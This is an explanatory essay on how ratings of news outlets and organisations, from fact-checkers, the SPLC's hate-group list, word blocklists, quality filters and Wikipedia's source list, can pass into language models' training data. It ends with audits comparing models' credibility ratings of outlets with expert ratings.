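Raters of news outlets agree better on the order of outlets than on their scores. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. For each pair of sets they computed a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The table gives scores for six outlets from four of the sets, each rescaled from 0 to 1.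 Ad Fontes Media has panels of left-wing, right-wing and centrist analysts rate articles. The eight fact-checkers rated how much they trusted each site, and Lasser's team combined existing lists.

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Eight fact-checkers | Lasser's team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| *USA Today* | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
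| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All four sets put the two newspapers on top and Before It's News at or near the bottom. They disagree more about the partisan outlets in between. Media Bias/Fact Check places Common Dreams, a left-wing site, well above Fox News, and the other three place it below. A developer who kept only outlets scoring at least 0.60 would keep Common Dreams and drop Fox under the first set, keep both under the second, and drop both under the other two. Some of the disagreement arises because raters use their scales differently, as Lin and colleagues point out, but a fixed cut-off doesn't correct for that.

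Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) records have a worse reputation for disagreement. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six of them in *Aggregate Confusion*. They attributed 56% of the divergence to measurement (how a rater assesses a topic), 38% to scope (which topics it covers) and only 6% to weight (how much each topic counts). For example, two raters might both cover the treatment of workers, but one might look at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. If news ratings work the same way, differences in weights, which NewsGuard publishes, would explain the least of the disagreement between raters.

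Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect," in which a rater's overall view of a company influenced the scores it gave that company on specific topics. A news analyst who distrusts an outlet might likewise mark it down on several criteria. A developer who used the scores for each criterion instead of the total would then still inherit the analyst's general opinion.

An earlier version of the study, with five raters, found an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan, where the team worked. Credit ratings agree much more closely. Berg (2025), in a later article with the same title, explains that ESG ratings lack the single measurable outcome that credit ratings have. Yet 0.61 is well within the range that Lin's team found for news raters and called a high level of correspondence. That much agreement is useful to a researcher ranking thousands of websites, but less reassuring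 to the owner of one website near the cut-off.

### When agreement is weak evidence

When one fact-checker copies another, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right. Suppose each judges nine claims in ten correctly as true or false. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 81% of claims and both are wrong on 1%. They then agree on 82% of claims, and a shared verdict is right 81 times in 82. If the second copies the first, they agree on every claim, but a shared verdict is right only nine times in ten.

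Raters consult each other. In April 2021 Snopes rated "Unproven" a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. PolitiFact cited that article three days later but rated the rumour "False". Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings. One of them, the Iffy index, consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check had given low credibility ratings, and another, by Lasser's team, drew on lists from other media and fact-checking organisations. The six sets therefore contain fewer than six independent opinions. Lin's team combined the ratings into a single score and acknowledged that any bias common to all the sources would remain in it.

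Raters who never read each other's work can still share a profession and a political outlook. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the ratings of three professional fact-checkers with those of 1,128 ordinary Americans on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged. The fact-checkers researched the articles, while the public saw only the headline and opening. The average rating of a small, politically balanced crowd matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. A liberal outlook peculiar to fact-checkers can't easily explain that result, although the fact-checkers and the public could still share a mistake.

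### Verdicts packaged for machines

Fact-checkers can make their verdicts readable by software using ClaimReview, a standard set of tags added to a web page's code. The tags identify the claim, the person who made it, the verdict and the organisation that reached it, so search engines and social networks can find the verdict without interpreting the article. A developer who turns these records into training examples can leave out the organisation's name, which removes the attribution.

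Researchers also collect verdicts into datasets for training and testing software that detects falsehoods. One of the best known is LIAR, which the computer scientist William Yang Wang released in 2017. It contains about 12,800 short statements, each with its PolitiFact rating, the speaker's party and a count of the speaker's past ratings. A program trained on LIAR can learn to predict a verdict from the speaker's record, and that record depends on which statements PolitiFact chose to check.

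Researchers lose some detail when they merge rating scales. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* reduces the verdicts to true and false, and counts Snopes's "Mixture" as false. That may be reasonable for a statistical study, but a model trained on such labels would learn to treat half-true claims as false.

The supply of new verdicts is also changing. In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would end its US programme of paying outside organisations to check posts. It replaced the programme with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which users write and rate corrections. In June 2025 Google said that it would stop displaying ClaimReview information in its search results. Ryan (2026), in *Three times as many fact-checking projects stopped as started in 2025*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026, down from a peak of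 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, but the count can't show how many closed because of Meta's decision.

Users' corrections may lead to verdicts similar to those of fact-checkers. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared contributors to X's system with users who replied to tweets with links to professional fact-checks. Where both groups had judged the same tweet, they agreed 80.2% of the time, and more often when they considered it misleading. A model trained on the notes would still inherit verdicts, but from volunteers instead of named organisations.

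### The hate-group list

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC) defines a hate group as an organisation whose principles, leaders' statements or activities attack or malign a whole class of people, typically for characteristics they can't change. A group can qualify without using violence or breaking the law. The "hate map" also shows groups that the SPLC classes as antigovernment, a separate category in which it has placed Moms for Liberty, a conservative parents' organisation. A group's presence on the map therefore doesn't always mean that the SPLC considers it a hate group.

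The dispute over the SPLC's hate-group list is mostly about conservative Christian organisations such as the Family Research Council and Alliance Defending Freedom. Few people object to the inclusion of the Ku Klux Klan. The SPLC has said it lists these Christian groups because they spread discredited claims about gay people, and that regarding homosexuality as unbiblical would not be enough for a listing. Critics reply that the SPLC uses the same term for the Klan and for organisations with ordinary religious views on marriage and abortion. In *Testimony Before the House Committee on Judiciary*, Bangert (2026) described his employer, Alliance Defending Freedom, as a successful Supreme Court advocate that works with lawmakers from both parties. The SPLC's interim president told the same committee that hate and extremism had moved from online forums into federal agencies, according to The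 New York Sun's *In Defiant Hill Appearance*.

Critics also argue that the label is dangerous. The Daily Signal's *The Sneaky Way Corporate America Blacklists Conservatives* cites the gunman who attacked the Family Research Council in 2012. The attack is a reason for care in publishing the list, but it doesn't show that a designation is wrong. People who agree on what an organisation's leaders have said can still disagree about whether those statements malign a class of people and whether a lobbying group and a Klan chapter should share a label.

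The SPLC itself uses the label as a plain description. Its page about a campaign against the SPLC says the sponsors include "hate groups ACT For America, American Family Association, and Liberty Counsel". Developers usually remove the web address, and without it the sentence reads like a fact about three organisations.

### The fraud charges

In April 2026 a federal grand jury indicted the SPLC for wire fraud, bank fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Prosecutors allege that the SPLC secretly paid more than $3 million of donors' money to informants in violent extremist groups, including the Klan, according to Techdirt's *White Supremacists Spin DOJ’s SPLC Indictment To Legitimize Extremism & Expand Recruitment* (2026). The SPLC denies the charges, and its interim president, Bryan Fair, has said the informant programme "saved lives". Critics of the prosecution at Lawfare, a legal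 affairs site, argue the SPLC had no legal duty to tell donors about the programme.

A revised indictment followed in June. The SPLC asked the judge to consider sanctions because the Justice Department had given reporters an unsigned copy (CBS News, *Southern Poverty Law Center asks judge to weigh sanctions against DOJ*). It pleaded not guilty in July (Yaffee 2026, *SPLC pleads not guilty to superseding indictment that alleges defrauding donors*). On August 7 a federal judge in Alabama refused to dismiss the case as a vindictive prosecution because the SPLC had not shown the required animus (Law360, *SPLC Bid To Get Charges Tossed As Vindictive Falls Short*). The ruling did not decide whether the SPLC had defrauded anyone.

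A verdict in the criminal case won't settle whether the SPLC's designations are right, because the charges concern what it told donors and banks. Whether the Family Research Council belongs on the list depends on the Council's own words and the definition of a hate group. However, if the SPLC's money helped keep a Klan chapter going, the number of active groups on its map would partly reflect its own spending.

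People often treat the indictment of the SPLC as proof of wrongdoing. In *BlackRock, Microsoft, and Seven Other Companies Drop SPLC Screening*, a post on the conservative blog *Legal Insurrection*, Chastain (2026) wrote that the Justice Department had "exposed" the SPLC as a fraud, though no court had convicted it. The article that Techdirt republished describes white nationalist channels on Telegram that treated the indictment as proof that the SPLC had manufactured extremism. A model trained on such text could inherit these verdicts as easily as the SPLC's.

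### Dropping a list and retraining a model

Companies had used the list to decide which charities their employees could support through workplace giving schemes. O'Neil (2026) reported in *DoorDash to Stop Using SPLC List to Blacklist Conservatives* that DoorDash agreed to stop in June 2026. On October 28, Cathell (2026) reported in *Companies scrap SPLC's 'hate groups' corporate-giving screening tool* that other major companies had done the same, and Chastain put the number at nine. The advocacy group 1792 Exchange, which campaigned for the change, had earlier counted 252 companies that used the list to screen charities through Benevity, a donations platform. If that count was right, the nine are a small share of the companies that used the list.

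The indictment probably wasn't the only reason, because 1792 Exchange was already celebrating a year of its campaign by October. Benevity still offers the list but says that such options "are not a default setting", according to The Patriot Post's *Companies Dump SPLC* (2026). Simani (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities* that some sponsors of donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving, barred gifts to the SPLC after the charges. Those bans had nothing to do with using the SPLC's list.

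A company can stop using a list in a day, but a model keeps what it learned until its developer retrains it. A model whose training text ended in March 2026 may have learned the designations from years of news coverage, but it can't have learned of the indictment or the companies' decisions. Retraining may help less than expected, because the next collection of web text will still contain the old articles, and they may greatly outnumber the new ones. The developer can't delete the old articles as errors, because they accurately report that the SPLC listed a group.

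The wording a model learns affects how quickly its claims go out of date. "The SPLC listed this group in 2025" remains true even if the SPLC later removes the group. "This is a hate group" has no date or source, so a user can't tell that it came from a list that some companies have abandoned. Web search can add recent news, but the model then has to weigh a few search results against a judgment it learned in training. The model also shouldn't conclude from the companies' decisions that the designations were wrong, because a company may drop a list just to avoid controversy.

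### What remains untested in models

No published experiment appears to have measured how often language models repeat the SPLC's designations without attribution. A researcher could ask models to describe listed organisations and count how often they use "hate group", with and without naming the SPLC. The test would also need unlisted organisations with similar public statements, because a model might reach the judgment from a group's own words. Recent additions to the SPLC's map would be especially useful, because researchers could compare models trained before and after a group was listed. The SPLC added Turning Point USA in 2025, for example, though researchers would have to allow for other changes in coverage of the group, above all after the murder of its founder, Charlie Kirk, that September.

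The most specific public allegation concerns Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In *Is the Left's Censorship Industrial Complex Pulling the Strings Behind AI?*, a May opinion article in *The Daily Signal*, O'Neil (2026) argues that allies of the SPLC have influence at the company. The article quotes a passage on violent extremism from Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a public website about the company's safety work. In it, Anthropic says it has worked with three organisations "to validate model performance on extremism": a research lab at American University, a centre at the Middlebury Institute and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. Anthropic also says it has joined the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. A spokesperson told O'Neil that the company works with "well-established and nonpartisan" organisations to prevent violence.

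Some of the connections to the SPLC that O'Neil describes are close. Two former SPLC employees founded the Global Project, and one of them had run the department that publishes the hate map. The director of the American University lab sits on an SPLC advisory committee. The Middlebury centre has cited the SPLC in its research. O'Neil himself says the Forum has no close ties to the SPLC, though the Forum has suggested that companies use the map to identify extremists. The Global Project says it doesn't cover far-left extremism. If Anthropic relied heavily on the Global Project's tests, Claude could become better at recognising one side's extremists than the other's.

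The list could have reached Claude through these connections, but O'Neil offers no evidence that Claude learned from it. The quoted passage mentions neither the SPLC nor its designations, and experts can test whether a chatbot will write terrorist propaganda without asking it which lobbying groups are hateful. The article contains no answers from Claude. Evidence that Anthropic or its partners graded answers against the SPLC's list would support the allegation. A simpler check is to ask Claude to describe Focus on the Family, which O'Neil says is on the map, and see whether it uses the label and whether it names the SPLC.

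## Word blocklists, quality filters and Wikipedia's source list

A researcher who suspects that a model has absorbed the SPLC's list can search its answers for the words "hate group", but a list that a developer uses to discard web pages leaves no such phrase to find.

### The list of bad words

The best-documented case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers made this collection of English web text from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", whose creators had wanted to stop a search engine's autocomplete from suggesting rude words. The list included "sex", so the filter would have removed a clinic's advice on safe sex as well as pornography.

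*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the collection with a version made without the word list. The list cut the number of pages by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but the number of tokens by 21%, from 198 billion to 156 billion. Longer pages have more chances to contain a forbidden word, and the discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the length of those that stayed.

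The team sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be discarded. When the team read a sample of them, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

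They also estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets. The word list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. One likely reason is that the list includes a slur that Black speakers have reclaimed. The estimates are rough because web pages differ from tweets and the program can't identify who wrote a page.

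C4 would have had little African American English even without the word list. Pages in that dialect made up 0.07% of the finished collection, and the removal rate implies that their share would otherwise have been only about 0.11%.

The list's creators did not judge medical pages or anyone's dialect. Their choice of words became a verdict on those pages only because a developer used the list for a different purpose. Dodge and colleagues advised against using such lists to build training data.

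Removing an outlet can also change what a model learns about subjects unrelated to the outlet's reliability. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". This gap of 7.5 points was only 4.5 points in *New York Times* articles and was absent from Al Jazeera articles, so a developer who dropped Al Jazeera would remove some of the text without the gap. A model trained partly on C4 also associated "Jewish" with good qualities more often than "Arab", although the researchers did not show that the text caused this.

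### The filter behind GPT-3

For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI filtered web pages by how closely they resembled text it already considered good. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. They trained a simple program to distinguish two sets of text, each of about 240 million words. The first set combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. The second was a random sample of Common Crawl. The program told them apart with 91.7% accuracy. It could then give any new page a probability of being "high quality", meaning that its words and short phrases resembled those in the first set.

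Reddit users had therefore helped to define quality. British and American news sites dominated their contribution, with the BBC and *The Guardian* at the top and the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, in ninth place. Wikipedia's editors had voted in 2017 to stop citing the *Mail* in most circumstances, but the filter used both the *Mail* and Wikipedia as examples of good text.

The team ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers to find out whose writing scored well. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small. Scores were one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where a school had four times as many students. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

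Subject and style had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about five points.

The team used the filter to score 9,900 articles from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets it rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups. With that many articles, a large difference would have been hard to miss. The filter's scores also had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' marks on essays by people learning English, and it scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction.

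This filter was trained on respected sources, but it passed on their vocabulary and tone rather than their standards of accuracy. An invented news story can easily imitate that style.

### Filters in current open datasets

Some open datasets still begin with a blocklist of websites instead of words. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a list of 4.6 million web domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in a page's address. Schools use UT1, a public source of such lists, to control internet access. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates UT1 two or three times a week, and its section on adult sites has about 3.7 million entries. Other sections cover subjects such as gambling and blogs. A developer could use the same software to block a news rater's lowest-scoring outlets by adding their domains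 to the list.

RefinedWeb's developers also excluded Wikipedia and arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, because they expected users to add these high-quality sources separately. So a website's absence from a filtered dataset doesn't always mean that someone judged it to be bad.

Developers can next filter pages by a language model's rating of each one. The best-known example is FineWeb-Edu, which keeps the pages from a larger collection, FineWeb, that score high for educational value. New releases of FineWeb continued in 2025. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) applied the FineWeb-Edu scoring program to samples of FineWeb and found that about 9.7% of the text collected since 2022 scored high enough to be kept.

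Llama 3 supplied the original scores. If it had learned in training to rate some outlet poorly, it could have given lower scores to pages that carried the outlet's name, and the scoring program could have learned to do the same. A label-swap test, which scores the same page under different outlet names, would show whether the program does this.

### Which outlets admit crawlers

Publishers can also keep their pages out of a dataset by asking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, to stay away. They make the request in a public file called robots.txt, which can name particular crawlers, but compliance is voluntary.

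In February 2026, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good released a study by Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm in Washington. Page Gardner, a campaign consultant, runs PSG and founded Innovating for the Public Good. PSG commissioned the study, according to Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*. Dewey Square checked which of 27 AI crawlers could access 153 American news and political sites, then grouped the sites by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings.

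PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) reports that sites with "very low" factual ratings were about 90% accessible, while highly rated ones were less than 50% accessible. Far-right sites were nearly 80% accessible and centre-left ones less than 40%. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven crawlers considered most important in the study, while the median conservative or far-right outlet blocked none of them.

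Political consultants produced these figures from a small sample, but two larger academic studies found the same pattern for factual ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those with high ratings blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

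All three studies took their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern would hold with a different rater. Robots.txt files also don't record every block, because a site can refuse a crawler's requests without listing the crawler there. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them.

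The political pattern is less clear than the factual one. PSG Consulting describes the available text as skewed towards conservative material. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured the politics of about 15,200 websites differently, by the share of Democrats and Republicans among the Twitter users who had linked to each one. They found that 18.5% of sites with a balanced audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of strongly left-wing sites and 7.0% of strongly right-wing ones. By that measure, blocking tilts the available text towards partisan sites, about equally on the left and the right.

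### From access to training data

These studies cast doubt on the idea that training data simply favours highly rated outlets. Many of those outlets are withdrawing their pages, and the GPT-3 filter would not have compensated by discarding more pages from low-rated outlets. *Pressing Issues* goes further and states that models "are disproportionately trained on biased, low-fact and right-leaning sources", but it studied access, which doesn't establish what models were trained on.

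Suppose the web had 1,000 pages from highly rated outlets and 1,000 from poorly rated ones, and a crawler could copy 450 of the first group and 900 of the second. Highly rated outlets would supply a third of the collection. If the developer then removed 600 of the poorly rated pages as duplicates and licensed another 400 highly rated ones, the highly rated share would rise to 74%. Outsiders rarely know how many pages a developer removes as duplicates or licenses.

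*The Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals. PSG Consulting counted about a dozen public licensing agreements covering more than 50 publications, but argues that these don't correct the imbalance, because some conservative outlets have licences as well as websites open to crawlers.

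Blocking Common Crawl also leaves the copies it has already made in its archive. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 were blocking Common Crawl from those same pages. Some publishers now want the old copies deleted too, as Tobitt (2026) reported in June in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. Deletion would not affect the datasets that developers had already made from the archive.

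The best evidence about actual inclusion comes from FineWeb, where Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of the text in the 2020 release and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking could explain much of this fall, but other changes in what Common Crawl collects could also have contributed. A commercial developer may also add a great deal of other text.

A publisher that blocks crawlers collecting training data may still admit those that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of worlds biggest news websites now block AI training* found that, of the 50 biggest news sites, nine admitted Common Crawl's crawler and eight admitted Anthropic's training crawler, while 32 admitted the crawler Perplexity uses to answer questions. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*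 found that some chatbots retrieved articles even from publishers that had blocked their crawlers. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reported that more publishers now block AI crawlers by default, including Reuters and *Time*, which admit only approved ones.

Blocking also doesn't stop other people from writing about an outlet. If *The New York Times* withheld every article, a model could still learn from encyclopedias, blogs and rival newspapers that many people regard the *Times* as authoritative. Its training data would include descriptions of the paper's reputation but little of its reporting, so the model would be more likely to inherit other people's verdict.

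### How Wikipedia's editors rate a source

A model can learn such a reputation from Wikipedia, whose editors keep their own list of sources. An editor who doubts a source can raise it on a public page called the reliable sources noticeboard. Disputed cases often go to a "request for comment", a structured discussion that typically lasts about a month. An editor who took no part then writes up the result, and is supposed to judge the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of just counting votes. Sources that come up repeatedly go on the "perennial sources" list, with a summary and links to the discussions.

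The list had 356 domains in September 2021, 36 of them deprecated and 18 blacklisted, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023). By 2025 it had 880. It uses five ratings:

| Rating | What it means for an editor |
|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally fine to cite on subjects the source knows well |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on the case |
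| Generally unreliable | Normally find a better source |
| Deprecated | Avoid, except for such things as uncontroversial facts about the source itself |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links, usually because of spam or other abuse |

The last rating, "blacklisted", doesn't belong on a scale of accuracy, because Wikipedia can blacklist a site for spamming. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is both deprecated and blacklisted. *Timeline of Wikipedia–U.S. government conflicts* describes Heritage plans to unmask Wikipedia's editors with methods such as phishing, which would give editors a reason to block its links even if everything on its website were accurate. A developer who converted the five ratings into scores from 5 to 1 would lose the distinction between sites blocked for inaccuracy and sites blocked for other reasons.

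An outlet has no special right to appeal its entry on Wikipedia's source list. Its staff can disclose their connection and start a new discussion like anyone else, but they need new evidence or a change in the outlet's practices to persuade editors to reopen a recent decision. They can also ask for a review if they think someone summarised the discussion wrongly. NewsGuard names its analysts and contacts the publisher before issuing a rating. Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, though anyone can read their arguments.

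### From the list to a model

Wikipedia's source list affects a model mainly through Wikipedia's articles. If only a deprecated newspaper reports some claim about a politician, editors will tend to leave the claim out, and a model trained on Wikipedia won't encounter it there. The article won't mention the newspaper or the editors' distrust of it. When developers use Wikipedia to train a quality filter, as OpenAI did, its articles also influence which other pages the model learns from.

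Wikipedia's source list probably has a modest direct effect for most subjects. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) cites a finding that only 23% of English Wikipedia articles cite any source on the list. *What did Elon change?* (2025), which compares Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, found that 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations go to sources rated generally reliable and 2.9% to those rated generally unreliable. Editors evidently don't enforce the list strictly. The list may matter more for articles on current politics, which rely more on news.

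Wikipedia editions in other languages often have no equivalent list. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found such lists in 12 editions, with only six actively maintained. An outlet that English-speaking editors avoid may therefore still shape articles in another language, and a model trained on both editions will learn from both versions.

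### The Anti-Defamation League's entry

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) is an American Jewish organisation that tracks antisemitism and extremism. In June 2024, after a long request for comment, Wikipedia's editors rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, including antisemitism where the two subjects overlap. They still considered it generally reliable on other subjects, such as American extremist groups. Editors who wanted the lower rating argued that the ADL campaigns on Israel's behalf and treats some criticism of Israel as antisemitism. Its defenders cited its long experience and how often newspapers rely on its figures.

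Suppose the ADL counts a protest march as an antisemitic incident because of an anti-Zionist slogan. Before Wikipedia's editors ruled on the ADL's reliability, an article might have called the march antisemitic and cited the ADL. After the ruling, an editor could delete that sentence and cite the source list as the reason. The version left for a model to train on would contain neither the ADL's judgment nor the editors' judgment of the ADL.

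The rating is open to dispute because it depends partly on how to define antisemitism. A model that learned that "Wikipedia considers the ADL unreliable", but not that the rating covers only one subject, might also treat the ADL's research on neo-Nazis as unreliable.

Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so researchers could count how many statements citing the ADL disappeared after June 2024, though editors were revising those articles anyway because of the war in Gaza.

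### Congress and the source list

In March 2025 the ADL published *Editing for Hate*, a report that accused 30 Wikipedia editors of a coordinated campaign against Israel. Members of Congress relied on its findings in a letter to the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The letter notes that Wikipedia's arbitration committee had banned eight editors from articles about the conflict (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, 2025). Five of the eight were among the 30 the ADL had accused. The bans support some of the ADL's complaints about conduct, but they don't show that the rating of the ADL was wrong.

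In August 2025 two Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, opened a House inquiry into efforts to manipulate Wikipedia. The House Oversight Committee (2025) cited the ADL's report and research on pro-Kremlin networks in its letter to the Wikimedia Foundation. Bandler reported in *House panel probing organized efforts to distort Wikipedia including entries on Israel* that the ADL welcomed the inquiry. The committee was relying partly on an organisation that had its own dispute with Wikipedia's editors, so it would need to check the report's evidence independently, though the report could still be accurate.

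Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, criticised the source list that October. He pointed out that it rated CNN, MSNBC and the SPLC generally reliable but Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science, according to the Washington Examiner's *Cruz presses Wikipedia to address concerns ‘systemic bias’ is promoting left-wing ideology*. Cruz was also concerned about the effect on AI systems, according to the committee's *Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder who later became a prominent critic, calls the list a source blacklist. In *On the cybersecurity subcommittee’s Wikipedia investigation*, he cites it as evidence that the foundation acts as a publisher, and wants Congress to legislate.

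A lawyer for the foundation replied that volunteers write both the articles and the editorial policies, through public discussion. "We're not deciding what the editorial policies are," he said, according to *Ted Cruz doesn’t seem to understand Wikipedia, lawyer for Wikimedia says*. This answers the charge that the foundation controls the ratings, but the volunteers could still share a political outlook that affects the ratings, even if they discuss everything in public.

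Editors who defend the ratings say they judge sources on their record of checking facts and correcting errors, whatever their politics. The list rates *The Wall Street Journal*, whose opinion pages are conservative, as generally reliable and deprecates Occupy Democrats, a left-wing site. Like NewsGuard's pairs of outlets, these examples can't rule out a smaller bias in close cases. Fox News may be a close case, since editors have debated it many times.

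Wikipedia's source list rated the SPLC generally reliable, so editors could cite its hate-group designations in articles that could then enter a model's training data. But its entry there advised editors to name the SPLC when they repeated its labels.

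## Whether models rate news outlets as the raters do

The most direct way to look for inherited verdicts is to ask a model to rate news outlets and compare its ratings with those of experts. Several research teams have done this and generally found some agreement, though agreement alone doesn't show where a model's ratings came from.

### Nine models and 7,523 websites

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is the largest of these audits. Its latest version covers nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024, which are now several generations old. Yang and Menczer gave each model only a website's domain name, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or -1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the scores with Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings.

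All nine models rated 3,077 of the 7,523 sites. On those sites, the models' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. Larger models didn't consistently come closer to the experts' ratings than smaller ones from the same company. Newer models may agree more with the experts, though *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found similarly moderate agreement in 2026.

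If each model had simply learned the expert ratings, with random errors of its own, the correlation between two models would be about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The actual correlation is 0.79, about three times as high, so the models probably share something that isn't in the combined ratings. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of an outlet from overlapping collections of training text, though they say it remains unclear how the models learned to rate outlets. The models could also have learned from one rater whose opinions the combined score dilutes.

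Models often declined to rate less popular sites. Larger models declined more often than smaller ones from the same company, which tended to answer anyway and made more mistakes. When the researchers read the answers for 200 sites, they found that models had rated sites they had failed to identify and had confused one organisation with another. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, aldf.org. A model that had memorised scores by web address wouldn't have needed to know who ran the site.

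For 2,683 of the sites, Yang and Menczer had data on whether Democrats or Republicans shared them more on Twitter. They subtracted each site's expert rating from the model's score and compared the results for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Relative to the experts, all of the nine models except GPT-4 and o1-mini rated left-leaning sites significantly higher than right-leaning ones. With so many sites, even a small difference can be statistically significant, and Yang and Menczer don't report the size of the difference in points for most models.

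Any bias the models share with the experts cancels out in that subtraction. The combined ratings therefore can't explain the tilt, although a single rater or the rest of the training text could.

The ratings also changed when the researchers assigned the models a political role. Every model favoured right-leaning sites when given the role of a Republican, and all but o1-mini favoured left-leaning sites when given the role of a Democrat. The models' ratings were closer to the experts' ratings when they were given the role of a political independent than when they were given no role.

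### Homepages, keywords and human judges

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard had rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on between 85% and 97% of the unreliable sites. Some agreed much less often on the reliable sites. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of them unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

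Media Bias/Fact Check had also rated 916 of the sites. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its "high" and "low" credibility ratings, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick called about three-quarters of the "medium" sites unreliable. The models had to answer "reliable" or "unreliable", so they could not match a "medium" rating.

The mistakes were politically uneven here too. Among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, all six models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training data, which could lead models to reject legitimate conservative outlets that use some of the same words. A model that had accurately copied NewsGuard's ratings wouldn't make this mistake.

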